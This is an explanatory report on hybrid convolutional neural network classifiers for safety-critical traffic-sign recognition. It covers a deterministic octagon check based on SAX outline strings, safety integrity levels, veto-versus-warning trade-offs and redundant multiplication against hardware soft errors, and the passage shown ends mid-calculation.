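# Hybrid convolutional neural networks with reliability guarantees for safety-critical image classification

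## What a safety-critical image classifier has to guarantee

A convolutional neural network (CNN) is an image classifier that learns its task from labelled examples. It slides small numerical filters over a picture, passes the results through further layers of arithmetic and outputs one score for each class on a fixed list. Nobody writes down the rule a trained CNN uses to tell a stop sign from a speed limit sign, so an engineer cannot inspect it as she would the logic of a brake controller, which matters when a wrong answer can injure someone.

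One response is a hybrid classifier, which joins the CNN to at least one conventional component, an explicitly programmed part whose behaviour people can analyse in advance. This component checks, protects, bounds or overrides the network's output. Designers aim to guarantee something about the result that they could not guarantee about the network alone, and what they can guarantee depends on what causes the errors.

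### From pixels to a score

*Man vs. Computer* (Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues, 2012) describes a CNN small enough to follow layer by layer, which a team called IDSIA built to recognise German traffic signs. Its input is a colour picture of 48 × 48 pixels, stored as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. The first layer has 100 filters, each a 7 × 7 grid of numbers called weights. At every position, the filter multiplies each weight by the pixel value beneath it and adds up the products. Moving one filter across the picture produces a 42 × 42 map, with large values wherever the picture resembles the filter's pattern, such as an edge at a certain angle. If each filter spans all three colours, one value in the map takes 147 multiplications and the first layer takes about 26 million.

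An activation function then transforms each sum, commonly by replacing negative numbers with zero. Without some nonlinear step like this, any stack of layers would be equivalent to a single weighted sum. Pooling then keeps only the largest value in each 2 × 2 block, which makes the result less sensitive to small shifts of the sign within the picture. Two more rounds of filtering and pooling leave 250 maps of 3 × 3 values. The last two layers combine these values into 300 numbers and then into 43 raw scores, one per class of sign. Training adjusts the weights until the correct class tends to get the highest raw score on the training images.

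A last function, softmax, usually turns the raw scores z₁ to z₄₃ into positive numbers that add up to 1:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(z₄₃))

Softmax converts a network's raw scores into percentages that add up to 100%, but nothing in the formula makes them probabilities of being right. For example, if a network with three classes gives raw scores of 4 for "stop", 2 for "yield" and 1 for "no entry", softmax converts them to 84%, 11% and 4%. Doubling every raw score leaves the order of the classes unchanged on every image, so the network is right exactly as often as before, yet "stop" now scores 98%. Engineers have to measure on labelled images whether answers that score 98% are correct 98 times in 100. Softmax also divides the 100% among the listed classes only, so a network with 43 traffic-sign classes distributes the full 100% over traffic signs even when the photograph shows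 a shop front.

### The stop-sign task

Doran and Veljanovska (2024), in *Hybrid Convolutional Neural Networks with Reliability Guarantee*, chose the stop sign as their test case because it carries redundant information. The octagon is recognisable from the front and the back, and the colour shows approaching drivers that the sign applies to them. A classifier can fail by missing a stop sign or by reporting one that isn't there.

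A car that relies on the classifier may drive into a junction without giving way if the classifier misses a stop sign, or brake when the driver behind has no reason to expect it if the classifier reports a sign that isn't there. Which error is worse depends on the road and on whether the car acts on the report or only shows it to a driver. Designers can reduce false reports by requiring a higher score or confirmation from a second component, but the system will then usually miss more signs. A component that can only veto a "stop sign" report cannot recover a sign that the CNN missed. A single accuracy figure counts every mistake alike, so it doesn't distinguish missed signs from false ones.

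The standard dataset for testing is the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB), which has 51,840 images in 43 classes. Stallkamp and colleagues extracted the images from about ten hours of video, recorded by day on German roads in March, October and November 2010. They took a series of 30 images of each physical sign as the car approached it, and each sign appears in only one series, according to the official description, Institut für Neuroinformatik's *GTSRB dataset*. All images of a sign are in either the training set or the test set, so no network is tested on a physical sign it was trained on. At 30 images per sign, the 12,630 test images show only about 421 different signs.

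Two features of the set limit what a good score on it can prove. The organisers dropped classes with fewer than nine signs, which helped to cut the original 70 classes to 43, so the rarer signs are missing. Each image is also cropped around one sign, but a car's camera system has to find the sign in the full scene before classifying it. A sign missed on the road may never have reached the classifier.

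### Three causes of a wrong output

An execution error occurs when the hardware computes something other than what the network specifies. For instance, radiation can flip a bit in a memory cell or a multiplier without damaging the circuit. Engineers call this a soft error. Its effect depends on which bit flips. In the usual 32-bit format for fractional numbers, flipping the lowest bit of a weight of 0.5 changes it by about 0.00000006, while flipping the top bit of its exponent turns it into roughly 1.7 × 10³⁸. Citing earlier fault studies, Doran and Veljanovska warn that corrupted calculations, weights or input data may critically alter a CNN's result.

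A model error occurs when the hardware computes everything correctly but the network still misclassifies an image of the kind it was designed to handle. IDSIA's winning entry in the GTSRB competition, a committee of CNNs that pooled their outputs, classified 99.46% of the test images correctly, compared with 99.22% for the best human participant. Stallkamp and colleagues found that more than 15% of its roughly 68 mistakes came from one diamond-shaped right-of-way sign. Half of the images of that sign were so overexposed that the yellow centre had mostly vanished, and the committee got those wrong. Random hardware faults would be unlikely to concentrate on overexposed images of a single sign. Running the committee on one of these images on two fault-free processors would produce the same wrong answer both times.

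People rarely have trouble with this sign, because of its shape. On the group of signs with the most distinctive designs, human participants scored 100% and the committee 99.22%. The gap is small, but it gives some support to testing shape separately.

The remaining cause is the image itself. It may have been taken outside the operating conditions (the places, weather, distances and other circumstances that the designers' guarantee covers), or someone may have tampered with the sign. GTSRB contains only daytime images, so a high score on it is not evidence of how well a classifier works at night. *Synset Signset Germany* (2025) reports that a network trained on GTSRB scored 99.9% on GTSRB itself, 89.4% and 87.4% on two computer-generated versions of the same 43 classes, and 77.1% on another synthetic set. These figures show that the 99.9% score doesn't carry over to these other sets of images.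 They don't estimate how often the network would fail on the road, because part of the drop must come from the difference between photographs and renderings.

Adversarial examples, images designed to provoke a wrong classification, need not start from real traffic signs. *DARTS* (2018) made them from company-style logos and blank coloured discs as well as ordinary signs. Much of the research on these attacks, however, considers only changes to each image that stay below a small numerical limit. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), a report from a multidisciplinary workshop, argues that such limits poorly describe practical disturbances, which come from rain, fog or people altering the scene.

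The designers have to specify the operating conditions, so that a model error can be distinguished from an image outside those conditions. If the conditions include overexposed pictures, misclassifying the bleached diamond counts as a model error. If they exclude such pictures, the guarantee still formally holds, but it doesn't help the car unless some component can recognise overexposure and react to it.

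### Four kinds of guarantee

The most basic guarantee is correct execution, meaning that the output matches the result of the network's arithmetic. Designers usually obtain it through redundant execution, running the same computation two or more times and comparing the results. This can detect execution errors unless they corrupt every copy in the same way. It cannot detect the network's own classification mistakes, because every copy repeats them.

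A deterministic check is an explicit rule about the output. For example, Doran and Veljanovska treat a stop-sign classification as reliable only if a separately programmed test confirms an octagon. Such a rule can catch a wrong answer whatever its cause, provided the answer breaks the rule. However, the true label is not available in a moving car, a limit that *Science of Safe AI* notes for all monitoring during operation. The check therefore relies on a property that accompanies the right answer, so an octagonal advertisement misclassified as a stop sign would pass.

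A proof over a set of inputs establishes a statement for every image in the set, including images that nobody will ever photograph. The usual example is a robustness certificate. For a given image x and a limit ε, it establishes that the network assigns the same class to every image x′ whose pixel values each differ from those of x by at most ε. No disturbance or attack within that limit can therefore change the assigned class. The certificate does not establish that the class is correct, so an image that the network misclassifies can still have a valid certificate. *Science of Safe AI* adds that such proofs scale poorly to large networks and often cannot handle properties that concern meaning. "Contains a stop sign" is such a property, since no formula over pixel values defines it.

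A statistical bound uses labelled images held out from training to estimate, with a stated confidence, an upper limit on the classifier's error rate. Conformal prediction, a related method, returns a set of classes that contains the true one with a chosen probability. Both address model errors without requiring anyone to understand the network. However, neither guarantees a correct result for any particular image, and both assume that future images resemble the labelled sample. *Science of Safe AI* calls statistical methods brittle when that assumption fails and notes that they may miss rare events.

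| Guarantee | Execution error | Model error | Image outside the operating conditions, or tampering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct execution | Yes, for faults that the comparison exposes | No | No |
| Deterministic check | If the wrong answer breaks the rule | If the wrong answer breaks the rule | The same, if the check itself still works on such an image |
| Proof over a set of inputs | No | Only changes of answer within the set | Only for images within the set |
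| Statistical bound | No | Yes, as an average rate | No |

The last two rows have a "no" for execution errors because a proof describes the network as mathematics, and a test result describes how it ran on the test machine. If the car's processor computes something different, neither applies to the car, so both depend on that processor executing the network correctly.

### What the safety standards ask for

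Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on a system operating correctly in response to its inputs (International Electrotechnical Commission [IEC], 2022). IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, grades each safety function by a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4. For a function that is needed only occasionally, the level corresponds to a range for the probability that it fails dangerously when called on. For a function in frequent or continuous use, the level corresponds to a rate of dangerous failures per hour.

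| SIL | Probability of dangerous failure on demand | Risk reduction factor | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The risk reduction factor is the inverse of the failure probability. In IEC's example, a plant without protection would have a fatal accident about once in 10 years, and a SIL 1 safety function with a factor of 80 reduces that to once in 800 years. Guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive sets the boundary between occasional and frequent use at one demand a year. Most cars meet stop signs far more often than that, so the hourly column applies to a stop-sign recogniser.

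The committee's 0.54% error rate cannot be read as a SIL, even though it falls in the table's range for SIL 2. The error rate counts mistakes per photograph over all 43 classes, including harmless ones, whereas a SIL applies to a complete safety function, from the camera to the brakes, and not to a CNN on its own.

The numerical ranges are only part of the requirement. IEC separates random hardware failures, caused by physical degradation, from systematic failures, such as a wrong specification or a software error, and gives the systematic ones as the reason for having SILs. It cites a British study of 34 control-system incidents in which 44% had their primary cause in the specification, and more than 60% in faults present before the system went into service. The sample is small and comes from chemical plants and machinery. But a CNN's model errors resemble these built-in faults much more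 than they resemble a worn-out part, because the same image produces the same mistake every time, and calculating the chip's failure rate will not reveal them.

Aviation assigns each function a design assurance level (DAL) based on the worst effect of its failure. adacovex's *DO-178C DAL Levels*, the documentation of a compliance-checking tool, reserves level A for failures that prevent continued safe flight and landing. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What is safety-certifiable avionics hardware that meets Design Assurance Levels (DAL)?* (2016), a level B failure could kill some people, a level C failure would probably cause serious injuries, a level D failure has minor consequences, and a level E failure has no effect on the aircraft's operation or the pilot's workload.

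At a higher DAL, the developer must meet more certification objectives. These can range from planning and requirements to verification and configuration management, according to DASA, Australia's defence aviation regulator. Trained networks don't fit this scheme well. For levels A to C, adacovex checks that every high-level requirement traces to marked places in the source code. The requirement "Recognise a stop sign" doesn't trace to any particular line or weight in a CNN, but "Report a stop sign only if the outline is an octagon" traces to code if a conventional component carries out the test.

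## Checking a stop-sign classification by its shape

To apply the octagon rule, Doran and Veljanovska propose a program that recognises an octagon in a photograph and a way to join it to the CNN. Their CNN sorts images into the 43 GTSRB classes. A qualifier must confirm a classification before the system treats it as reliable, and theirs covers only the stop sign. Classifications into the other 42 classes are only as reliable as the network itself. Doran and Veljanovska (2024) defend this narrow focus in *An Early-Stage Workflow Proposal for the Generation of Safe and Dependable AI*, arguing that many applications need reliable answers for only a few of the classes a network can identify.

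### Two ways to attach the check

In the simpler arrangement, the qualifier and the CNN process the same photograph in parallel. The CNN computes its scores on ordinary hardware, while the qualifier finds the edges in the photograph, extracts the outline of the sign and decides whether it is an octagon. Only the qualifier and the final comparison of the two answers need protection against soft errors. A flipped bit in the CNN may still cause it to classify a round speed limit sign as a stop sign, but the comparison then detects the mistake because the qualifier has not found an octagon.

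This arrangement duplicates work, because the first layer of a CNN usually detects edges too. In the second arrangement, the CNN and the qualifier therefore share that layer. One of its filters becomes a fixed edge filter, which the system executes reliably, for example by performing every multiplication twice. The filter's output goes to both the shape program and the next layer of the CNN. The other filters and layers run unprotected. The researchers chose AlexNet, which has 96 filters in its first layer, so protecting one filter covers about 1% of that layer's arithmetic.

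In their follow-up paper, Doran and Veljanovska call the design a "single protected channel pattern", after an established way of admitting data from an unreliable source into a reliable system. The source can be a poor sensor or, in this case, a neural network. A validator between the two must establish that the data can be relied on. Developers can therefore train the CNN with common tools such as TensorFlow or PyTorch without the slow and expensive process of qualifying those tools for safety work. However, the guarantee can be no better than the outline test.

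### From a photograph to a string of letters

An edge is a place where brightness changes abruptly, and a Sobel filter measures that change. Sobel-x is a 3 × 3 grid with the rows (−1, 0, 1), (−2, 0, 2) and (−1, 0, 1). Each number is multiplied by the pixel value at its position, and the products are added. On a uniform patch of sky, the sum is 0. Where a dark background with pixel values of 50 meets a bright sign with values of 200 on its right, the sum is 4 × 150 = 600. Sobel-y is the same grid turned 90 degrees, and it responds to changes from top to bottom. The square root of the sum of the two squared results gives the strength of an edge in any direction.

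The program then needs one closed outline. *Performance Examination of Symbolic Aggregate Approximation in IoT Applications* (Veljanovska and Doran, 2024) explains the rest of the procedure, starting from an image in which the shape is white and everything else is black. Producing such an image from a street photograph is a separate task, since the strongest edges may belong to the word STOP, the post or a branch behind the sign.

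From the black-and-white image, the program computes the centroid, (x꜀, y꜀), by averaging the coordinates of all white pixels. It then measures the distance from the centroid to the outline at each angle θ:

r(θ) = √((x(θ) − x꜀)² + (y(θ) − y꜀)²)

With one measurement per degree, the outline becomes a list of 360 numbers. An octagon produces eight peaks in this list, one for each corner, and a triangle produces three. Moving the sign within the picture does not change the list, because the centroid moves with the sign.

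Symbolic Aggregate approXimation (SAX), a method for condensing a series of measurements, shortens the list to a string of letters. The program first subtracts the mean from every value and divides by the standard deviation, so that a near sign and a distant one give the same curve. It then cuts the series into equal segments, replaces each segment with its average, and assigns each average a letter, with *a* for the lowest values. With three letters, the boundaries between them are −0.43 and 0.43 standard deviations; with four, they are −0.67, 0 and 0.67. *Particle Swarm Optimization of Information-Content Weighting of Symbolic Aggregate Approximation* (2013) explains that these boundaries divide a bell curve into equal areas because SAX assumes that normalised measurements follow such a curve. In an example from *Algebraic Topology for Data Scientists* (2023), SAX reduces 128 measurements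 to eight averages and then to the string baabccbc.

If the outline of an ideal octagon is divided into 32 segments and encoded with three letters, each segment covers 11.25 degrees and four segments span one side. The two segments next to the corners average 0.83 standard deviations above the mean and receive a *c*, while the two in the middle average 0.83 below it and receive an *a*. The whole outline is therefore encoded as *caac* repeated eight times. With only eight segments, each would cover 45 degrees, one full cycle of the pattern, so all eight averages would be equal and the octagon would be indistinguishable from a circle.

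If the sign turns by half a segment, or 5.6 degrees, its string changes from caac to cbab. Veljanovska and Doran allow for such small shifts when they compare two strings letter by letter. Identical or neighbouring letters add nothing to the distance, and other pairs add the gap between their boundaries, which is 0.86 for an *a* and a *c*. The distance between caac and cbab is therefore zero. After a turn of a full segment, the string becomes ccaa, which differs from caac at 16 of the 32 positions and gives a distance of about 13.8. To cover larger rotations, the researchers generate synthetic images of each shape turned in three dimensions and store a string for each image. They then give a new outline the class of the nearest stored string.

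Matching an outline to the nearest stored string always gives a result, however far away that string is. If the stored shapes are an octagon, a triangle and a circle, a heart-shaped sign will be classified as one of them, so a qualifier also needs a maximum distance beyond which it rejects the outline. Veljanovska and Doran made sure that no string belongs to two shapes, but ties can still occur because two different strings can be at distance zero from each other. In a three-letter alphabet, *b* is a neighbour of both other letters, so a string of only *b*'s matches every stored string perfectly. A larger alphabet makes such ties rarer but increases sensitivity to noise.

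The standard SAX distance never exceeds the true distance between the two original series, a proven property that the particle-swarm paper cites. A large distance between strings therefore proves that two outlines differ, but a small one doesn't prove that they are alike. This is useful for searching a database, because the program can discard poor candidates without losing a good one. A safety qualifier needs the opposite assurance, that a small distance means the shapes are alike, because it is meant to prevent the wrong shape from being accepted.

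### How little an octagon differs from a circle

The corners of a regular octagon lie at a distance R from the centre, and the midpoints of its sides lie at R × cos 22.5°, or about 0.924R. The shape program therefore relies on a difference of only 7.6%, compared with 50% for an equilateral triangle.

| Outline | Smallest radius as a share of the largest | Variation at R = 50 pixels | Variation at R = 15 pixels |
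|---|---|---|---|
| Triangle | 0.500 | 25.0 | 7.5 |
| Square | 0.707 | 14.6 | 4.4 |
| Octagon | 0.924 | 3.8 | 1.1 |
| Circle | 1.000 | 0 | 0 |

Veljanovska and Doran show distinct curves for an octagon, a triangle and a circle. On the road, distinguishing the octagon from the circle matters most, since many of the signs a CNN could confuse with a stop sign are round, including the red "no entry" disc. Normalisation makes these two shapes harder to separate because a perfect circle's curve has no variation, so dividing by the standard deviation magnifies small pixel errors. The researchers observe this but find the circle's curve still recognisable, because its noise fluctuates much faster than the octagon's eight regular peaks.

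That holds as long as the peaks stand out from the noise. The distances in an ideal octagon have a standard deviation of 0.0225R, which is 1.1 pixels for a sign with a radius of 50 pixels and 0.34 pixels for one with a radius of 15. Rounding an edge to the nearest whole pixel produces errors with a standard deviation of about 0.29 pixels, so on the small sign the variation due to the corners is barely larger than the rounding error. Averaging within segments helps, but at that size a segment of 11.25 degrees contains only about three pixels of outline, and the averages for corner and side segments differ by only 0.56 pixels.

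An edge detector for distant signs therefore has to locate edges to a fraction of a pixel. If the image is sharp, it can do this by interpolating between neighbouring brightness values. If blur pushes the whole outline outwards by one pixel, subtracting the mean removes the error, but errors that vary around the rim are harmful. For instance, a stop sign has a narrow white border, and a detector that follows the border's outer edge against dark trees may switch to its inner edge against a bright sky. The radius then jumps by the width of the border, which can amount to a good part of the 7.6%.

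A stop sign covers more pixels as the car approaches, but the car then has less time to stop. Suppose the sign measures 0.9 metres between opposite sides, and a one-metre object ten metres away spans 100 pixels in the camera. The sign then has a radius of 15 pixels at about 32 metres and reaches 50 pixels only at about 10 metres. A car travelling at 50 km/h needs roughly 26 metres to stop if it takes one second to react and then brakes hard. At that distance, the radius is 19 pixels and the variation is 1.4 pixels. A camera with a longer lens or more pixels would improve these figures in proportion. Enlarging the crop in software would not help, because it would enlarge every edge error by the same factor as the sign.

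### Tilted, hidden and false octagons

A sign turned about its post looks narrower. At an angle of 22.5 degrees to the camera, its width shrinks by 7.6%, to cos 22.5° of the original. By coincidence, the midpoints of a stop sign's sides are also 7.6% closer to its center than its corners are. The turn therefore adds a slow swing to the list of distances, with two peaks per circuit of the outline, that is as large as the eight-peak pattern the program looks for. The stored strings for three-dimensional rotations address this. However, adding strings for steeper tilts makes the check accept more other shapes as well as reject fewer stop signs, because those shapes also have more strings to match.

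Hiding a small part of a stop sign can greatly distort its measured outline. A branch that covers one eighth of the rim, down to 70% of the radius, hides about 6% of the sign. The centroid of the visible part moves away from the gap by about 5% of the radius, so distances to the outline shrink on one side and grow on the other. This swing of about 10% exceeds the octagon's own variation of 7.6%, even without counting the dent left by the branch. Together, the dent and the shift more than triple the standard deviation of the distances, and dividing by it flattens the seven visible corners. A person would still see an octagon, because people fill in the missing corner from the straight sides. A program could do something similar by fitting straight lines to the visible sides, but SAX compares the outline as a whole.

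The most common real octagon on the road that passes the check is the back of a stop sign facing traffic from another direction. The system then depends entirely on the CNN to detect that the red face is missing. A picture of a stop sign on a billboard is harder to reject, because its outline and colours both match and neither component has information about whether the sign applies to the road. The check does add an obstacle for the adversarial images that *DARTS* made from blank coloured discs, which would have to resemble an octagon as well as fool a CNN. But an attacker who knows about the check can start from an octagonal logo.

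### An edge filter inside AlexNet

The shared arrangement replaces one of the CNN's learned filters with a Sobel filter. Doran and Veljanovska tested whether the CNN still works after this change, using an AlexNet trained on GTSRB. They chose AlexNet because its input is 227 × 227 pixels, a size they consider barely acceptable for deterministic edge detection. Each of its 96 first-layer filters covers 11 × 11 pixels in three colour channels. In the first experiment, they replaced one filter of the trained network with Sobel-x in one channel, Sobel-y in the next and Sobel-x again in the last. The replacement did not substantially change the overall accuracy or the confusion matrix, which counts how often the network gives each possible answer for each true class.

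They then replaced each of the 96 filters in turn and plotted the network's confidence in the "stop" class. This time the confidence varied considerably with the choice of filter. The network evidently relies on some filters, while others add little to what the remaining 95 provide. A designer can therefore try them all to find one that the edge filter can replace with little loss of confidence. But the plot covers only the stop class, and a filter that is dispensable for stop signs might matter for some other sign.

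In a further experiment, the researchers put the Sobel filter in place before training so that the other filters could adapt to it. They used a TensorFlow setting meant to freeze the filter, but its values still changed slightly after each batch of images or each pass through the training set, so they reset it every time. This drift matters for safety because an analysis of the shape check assumes known filter values. The network reached the same accuracy whether the filter was inserted before or after training. The researchers conclude that fixing the filter does no visible harm and leave open whether training benefits from it.

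These experiments show that AlexNet tolerates replacing a well-chosen filter. They don't test whether that filter's output is good enough for the shape program. One reason to doubt this is the output's low resolution. In the standard AlexNet, the first-layer filters move four pixels at a time, so their output is a map of only 55 × 55 values. Even a sign that fills the input has a radius of about 31 cells in this map, and its corners stand out by 2.3 cells.

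The other reason is the way a CNN combines colour channels. An ordinary convolution adds the results for all three channels. If an edge is equally strong in each, the mixed filter computes twice the horizontal change plus the vertical change, instead of the square root of the sum of their squares, so its response depends on the direction of the edge. On a bright octagon against a dark background, the strongest side produces three times the response of the weakest, and four of the eight sides produce negative values. AlexNet's activation function replaces negative values with zero, which would erase half of the outline. The shape program would have to read the filter's output before that step, ignore whether values are positive or negative, and accept a wide range of edge strengths. Two separate filters, one for each direction, would avoid the problem and still leave 94 for the network to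 learn.

Speed is a lesser obstacle. Doran and Veljanovska's unoptimised shape program takes nearly two seconds per image, but Veljanovska and Doran cut the time for SAX on a PC from 1.22 seconds to 0.013 by rewriting it in C. The C version took 0.093 seconds on a small 64 MHz processor of the kind found in battery-powered sensors, which is fast enough for about ten images per second. They report only execution times, not how often the program identifies a shape correctly.

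### What a veto costs in missed signs

Doran and Veljanovska don't give an error rate for the shape check either, so its effect on the whole system can only be worked out for assumed values. The qualifier acts as a logical AND: the system reports a reliable stop sign only if the CNN and the shape program both say yes. If the CNN misses 1% of stop signs and the shape check rejects 5%, and the errors are independent, the share that gets through is

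0.99 × 0.95 = 0.9405

The system misses the remaining 5.95%, almost six times as many as the CNN alone. The total would be similar if the two did not fail independently. It would be 5% if the shape check rejected every sign that the CNN missed, and 6% if the two never failed on the same sign. The total would stay below 2% only if the shape check rejected no more than about 1% of real stop signs, counting bent, faded and partly hidden ones.

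The shape check reduces how often other signs are accepted as stop signs. Suppose that the car passes 20,000 other signs for every 1,000 stop signs, that the CNN mistakes one in 1,000 of those other signs for a stop sign, and that the shape check accepts 2% of outlines that aren't octagons. If the CNN and the shape check make errors independently, the table shows how often each of the four combinations of their answers occurs.

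| Answers | Among 1,000 stop signs | Among 20,000 other signs |
|---|---|---|
| CNN and shape check both report a stop sign | 940.5 | 0.4 |
| Only the CNN does | 49.5 | 19.6 |
| Only the shape check does | 9.5 | 399.6 |
| Neither does | 0.5 | 19,580.4 |

The veto removes all but 0.4 of the 20 false stop signs that the CNN alone would produce, but it also makes the system miss 49.5 more real signs. With these numbers, the veto is worthwhile only if detecting a false stop sign does at least two and a half times as much harm as missing a real one. The assumption of independence does matter here. If most of the CNN's false stop signs come from objects that look octagonal, the veto will remove far fewer of them, but the system will still miss just as many real signs.

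The earlier paper *Examining Redundancy in the Context of Safe Machine Learning* (Doran, 2020) suggests why the AND seemed natural. It states that danger in functionally safe classification typically arises from false positives. This is true of a machine that starts moving once a classifier reports that the area is clear. If the qualifier wrongly withholds confirmation, the machine stands still, which hurts production but not people. For a car approaching a junction, the dangerous mistake is usually a missed sign, and withholding the report leaves the car moving. The stop sign is therefore a poor example for justifying a veto, though it illustrates the shape test well.

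If the system instead reported a stop sign whenever either component did, it would miss only 0.5 of the 1,000 signs but would report about 420 false ones, most of them because the shape check accepted some other outline.

### Disagreement as a warning

The system can instead treat a stop sign as confirmed when both components report one, and issue a warning when only one does. In the example, the car then fails to react to 0.5 in 1,000 stop signs, compared with 10 for the CNN alone. This requires the shape program to examine every sign the car finds. Running it only after the CNN has reported a stop sign would take less computation, but would miss the 9.5 stop signs per 1,000 that only the shape check recognises.

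This second kind of warning covers a case that the veto cannot. If someone puts stickers on a stop sign so that the CNN classifies it as a speed limit sign, the outline is still an octagon. No other common road sign has that shape, which drivers can recognise even under snow. The system can therefore detect the contradiction between the octagon and the label "speed limit" without determining which component is wrong.

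The value of a warning depends on what the car does next. It might slow down gently, alert the driver or check whether its map shows a junction. It can also wait for more images as it approaches. Between 32 and 20 metres, the radius in the earlier example grows from 15 to 24 pixels, which makes the corners easier to measure. More images won't help if the sign is bent or half covered by a branch, because the shape check will reject it frame after frame.

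False warnings are the main weakness. The table contains 59 warnings for real stop signs and 419 for other signs, so about one warning in eight concerns a stop sign. A driver who sees seven false warnings for each real one will soon ignore them all, and a car that brakes each time will annoy or endanger the traffic behind it. Nearly all the false warnings come from the shape check, which accepts 2% of the many outlines that aren't octagons. Reducing that rate to 0.1% would cut the false warnings to about 40, but a stricter test would probably also reject more real octagons.

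### From road signs to factory parts

Doran and Veljanovska's later papers move away from traffic. In their workflow proposal, they describe an industrial application in which the system validates objects by simple shapes. They note that for complex tasks such as automated driving, others increasingly check a classifier with additional AI methods, such as expert systems that apply written rules. A factory suits the octagon test much better than a road does because engineers can fix the camera, the lighting and the distance. A part with a radius of 200 pixels shows 15 pixels of variation between corners and sides. If the check fails, the machine can stop or set the part aside.

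Most of that paper is about building such a system so that an assessor can follow each step. The developers would describe the CNN in ONNX, a file format that different AI tools can read. One small, qualified program would check that training had not changed the network's architecture. Another would divide the trained network into a part for reliable hardware, such as the edge filter, and a part for ordinary hardware. The first program would also confirm that the two parts together form the intended network. At the time of writing, the researchers were still finishing the design of both tools and had not decided whether the file should include the shape check.

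Veljanovska and Doran (2025), in *Workflow for Safe-AI*, again propose a lightweight development process that emphasizes reliability and what an assessor can qualify. Someone would still need to measure how many real signs or parts the shape check rejects and how many wrong ones it accepts. In the 2024 proposal, the researchers write that they have not yet analyzed the design exhaustively, partly because they lacked a suitable workflow.

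## Detecting arithmetic errors while the network runs

The octagon test can confirm a stop sign only if the computer runs it correctly. A flipped bit in the edge filter could erase part of the outline or add an edge that isn't in the photograph. Doran and Veljanovska therefore run the edge filter redundantly, using an algorithm that would also work for any other filter in the CNN.

### How a flipped bit reaches the output

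A soft error can occur in the memory that holds the weights, the circuits that multiply and add, or the control logic that steps through the layers. In AlexNet's first layer, a wrong product affects only one of the 3,025 values in a filter's output map, while a wrong weight can affect all of them and keeps doing so for every image until the system reloads it. If the control logic ends a loop too early, the chip leaves out part of the calculation.

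Later steps remove much of the damage from arithmetic errors. The activation function turns both −3 and −300 into zero, and pooling discards most values that are too small. Values that are far too large survive both steps and spread through the next layer. They alter the classification only if they change which class has the highest score, so it takes a larger error to change the result when "stop" leads by a wide margin than when it barely leads.

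Researchers study these effects by fault injection, in which they deliberately flip bits, usually in a simulation, and compare the output with that of an undisturbed run. Turco, Bellarmino and colleagues (2025), in *DOC*, flipped a random bit in a random weight of ResNet-20, a CNN that sorts small photographs into ten classes, and repeated this 4,160 times. About 2.2% of the classifications differed from those of the intact network. About 98.6% of these changes came from flips of the exponent's top bit, which produce huge weights. The other 1.4% are harder to detect because the intermediate values stay within their usual range. They occurred on images whose two highest scores were close together.

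Real faults often do more than flip a single bit. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) describes a simulation of faults in the individual logic gates of a graphics processor (GPU), which took more than three million simulator hours. In the simulation, single-bit flips made up a minority of the bit-flip errors, and some faults turned a value into zero, infinity or an invalid number. The errors also recurred at regular intervals across the processor's groups of parallel threads. A protection method that works against single flips may therefore perform worse on a real chip.

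### Multiply twice, compare, retry

In Doran and Veljanovska's algorithm, every arithmetic operation returns a result and a flag that shows whether the operation succeeded. A plain multiplication always sets the flag to true and serves as the baseline for measuring speed. A redundant multiplication computes the product twice and sets the flag to true only if the two products are equal. The convolution routine treats every operation as failed until its flag shows that it succeeded. A developer can also substitute other versions, such as one that computes the product three times and returns the majority result.

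If the two products differ, the routine rolls back to an earlier, trusted state and repeats the multiplication. Programs usually save their state only occasionally, so a rollback discards all the work since the last save. Here it discards only one multiplication, which matters when a car or other machine must produce its answer by a deadline.

The routine also keeps an error counter that works like a leaky bucket. Each failed operation adds a fixed amount to the counter, and each successful one subtracts 1, down to a minimum of zero. If the counter reaches a ceiling, the routine reports a failure. Suppose that a failed operation adds 10 and the ceiling is 20. An isolated soft error raises the counter to 10, but the repeated multiplication succeeds and the classification continues without interruption. Ten successes, including the repeated multiplication, return the counter to zero. If the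 repeated multiplication fails too, the counter reaches 20 and the routine reports a failure.

The amounts by which the counter rises and falls determine which defects are detected. In an accelerator whose 128 multipliers take turns, two per operation, one broken multiplier would make about every 64th operation fail. Each failed operation would succeed on the next pair of multipliers, and the counter would return to zero before the next failure. The results would remain correct, but the defect would go undetected. If the counter fell more slowly, it would expose the broken multiplier, but a few unrelated soft errors could then add up to a false report of a permanent fault.

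### What the timings show

Doran and Veljanovska timed the whole first layer of AlexNet on a desktop computer with an Intel i9-9900 processor. Each of the layer's 55 × 55 × 96 output values needs 11 × 11 × 3 = 363 multiplications, for a total of 105,415,200.

| Version | Time for the layer | Time per multiplication |
|---|---|---|
| TensorFlow's own routine | 0.05 s | 0.5 nanoseconds |
| Python, each product computed once | 301.91 s | 2.9 microseconds |
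| Python, each product computed twice | 648.87 s | 6.2 microseconds |

Duplication made the Python program 2.15 times slower, which is plausible for a second multiplication plus a comparison. Nearly all of the 2.9 microseconds must be Python overhead, such as calling functions and updating the counter, because the same processor needs half a nanosecond per multiplication when it runs TensorFlow. The factor of 2.15 therefore measures how long Python takes to work through more instructions, and doesn't predict how much time or area a redundant circuit would need. Such a circuit could use two multipliers side by side, which would take up about twice the area but hardly any more time, or compute every product twice on one multiplier, which would take about twice the time but hardly any more area.

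The 13,000-fold gap between redundant Python and TensorFlow compares a program that handles one number at a time with a highly optimised library, so it does not estimate how long redundant execution would take in hardware. The researchers expect much shorter times on their intended platform, a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits the developer can configure. The hybrid classifier also needs only one of the 96 filters, and running that filter would take the Python program about 6.8 seconds.

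### How far duplication reduces errors

Suppose that each multiplication has a probability of 10⁻⁹ of producing a wrong result, independently of all others. The probability of at least one wrong product in the first layer is then

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁹)^105,415,200 ≈ 1 − e^(−0.105) ≈ 0.10

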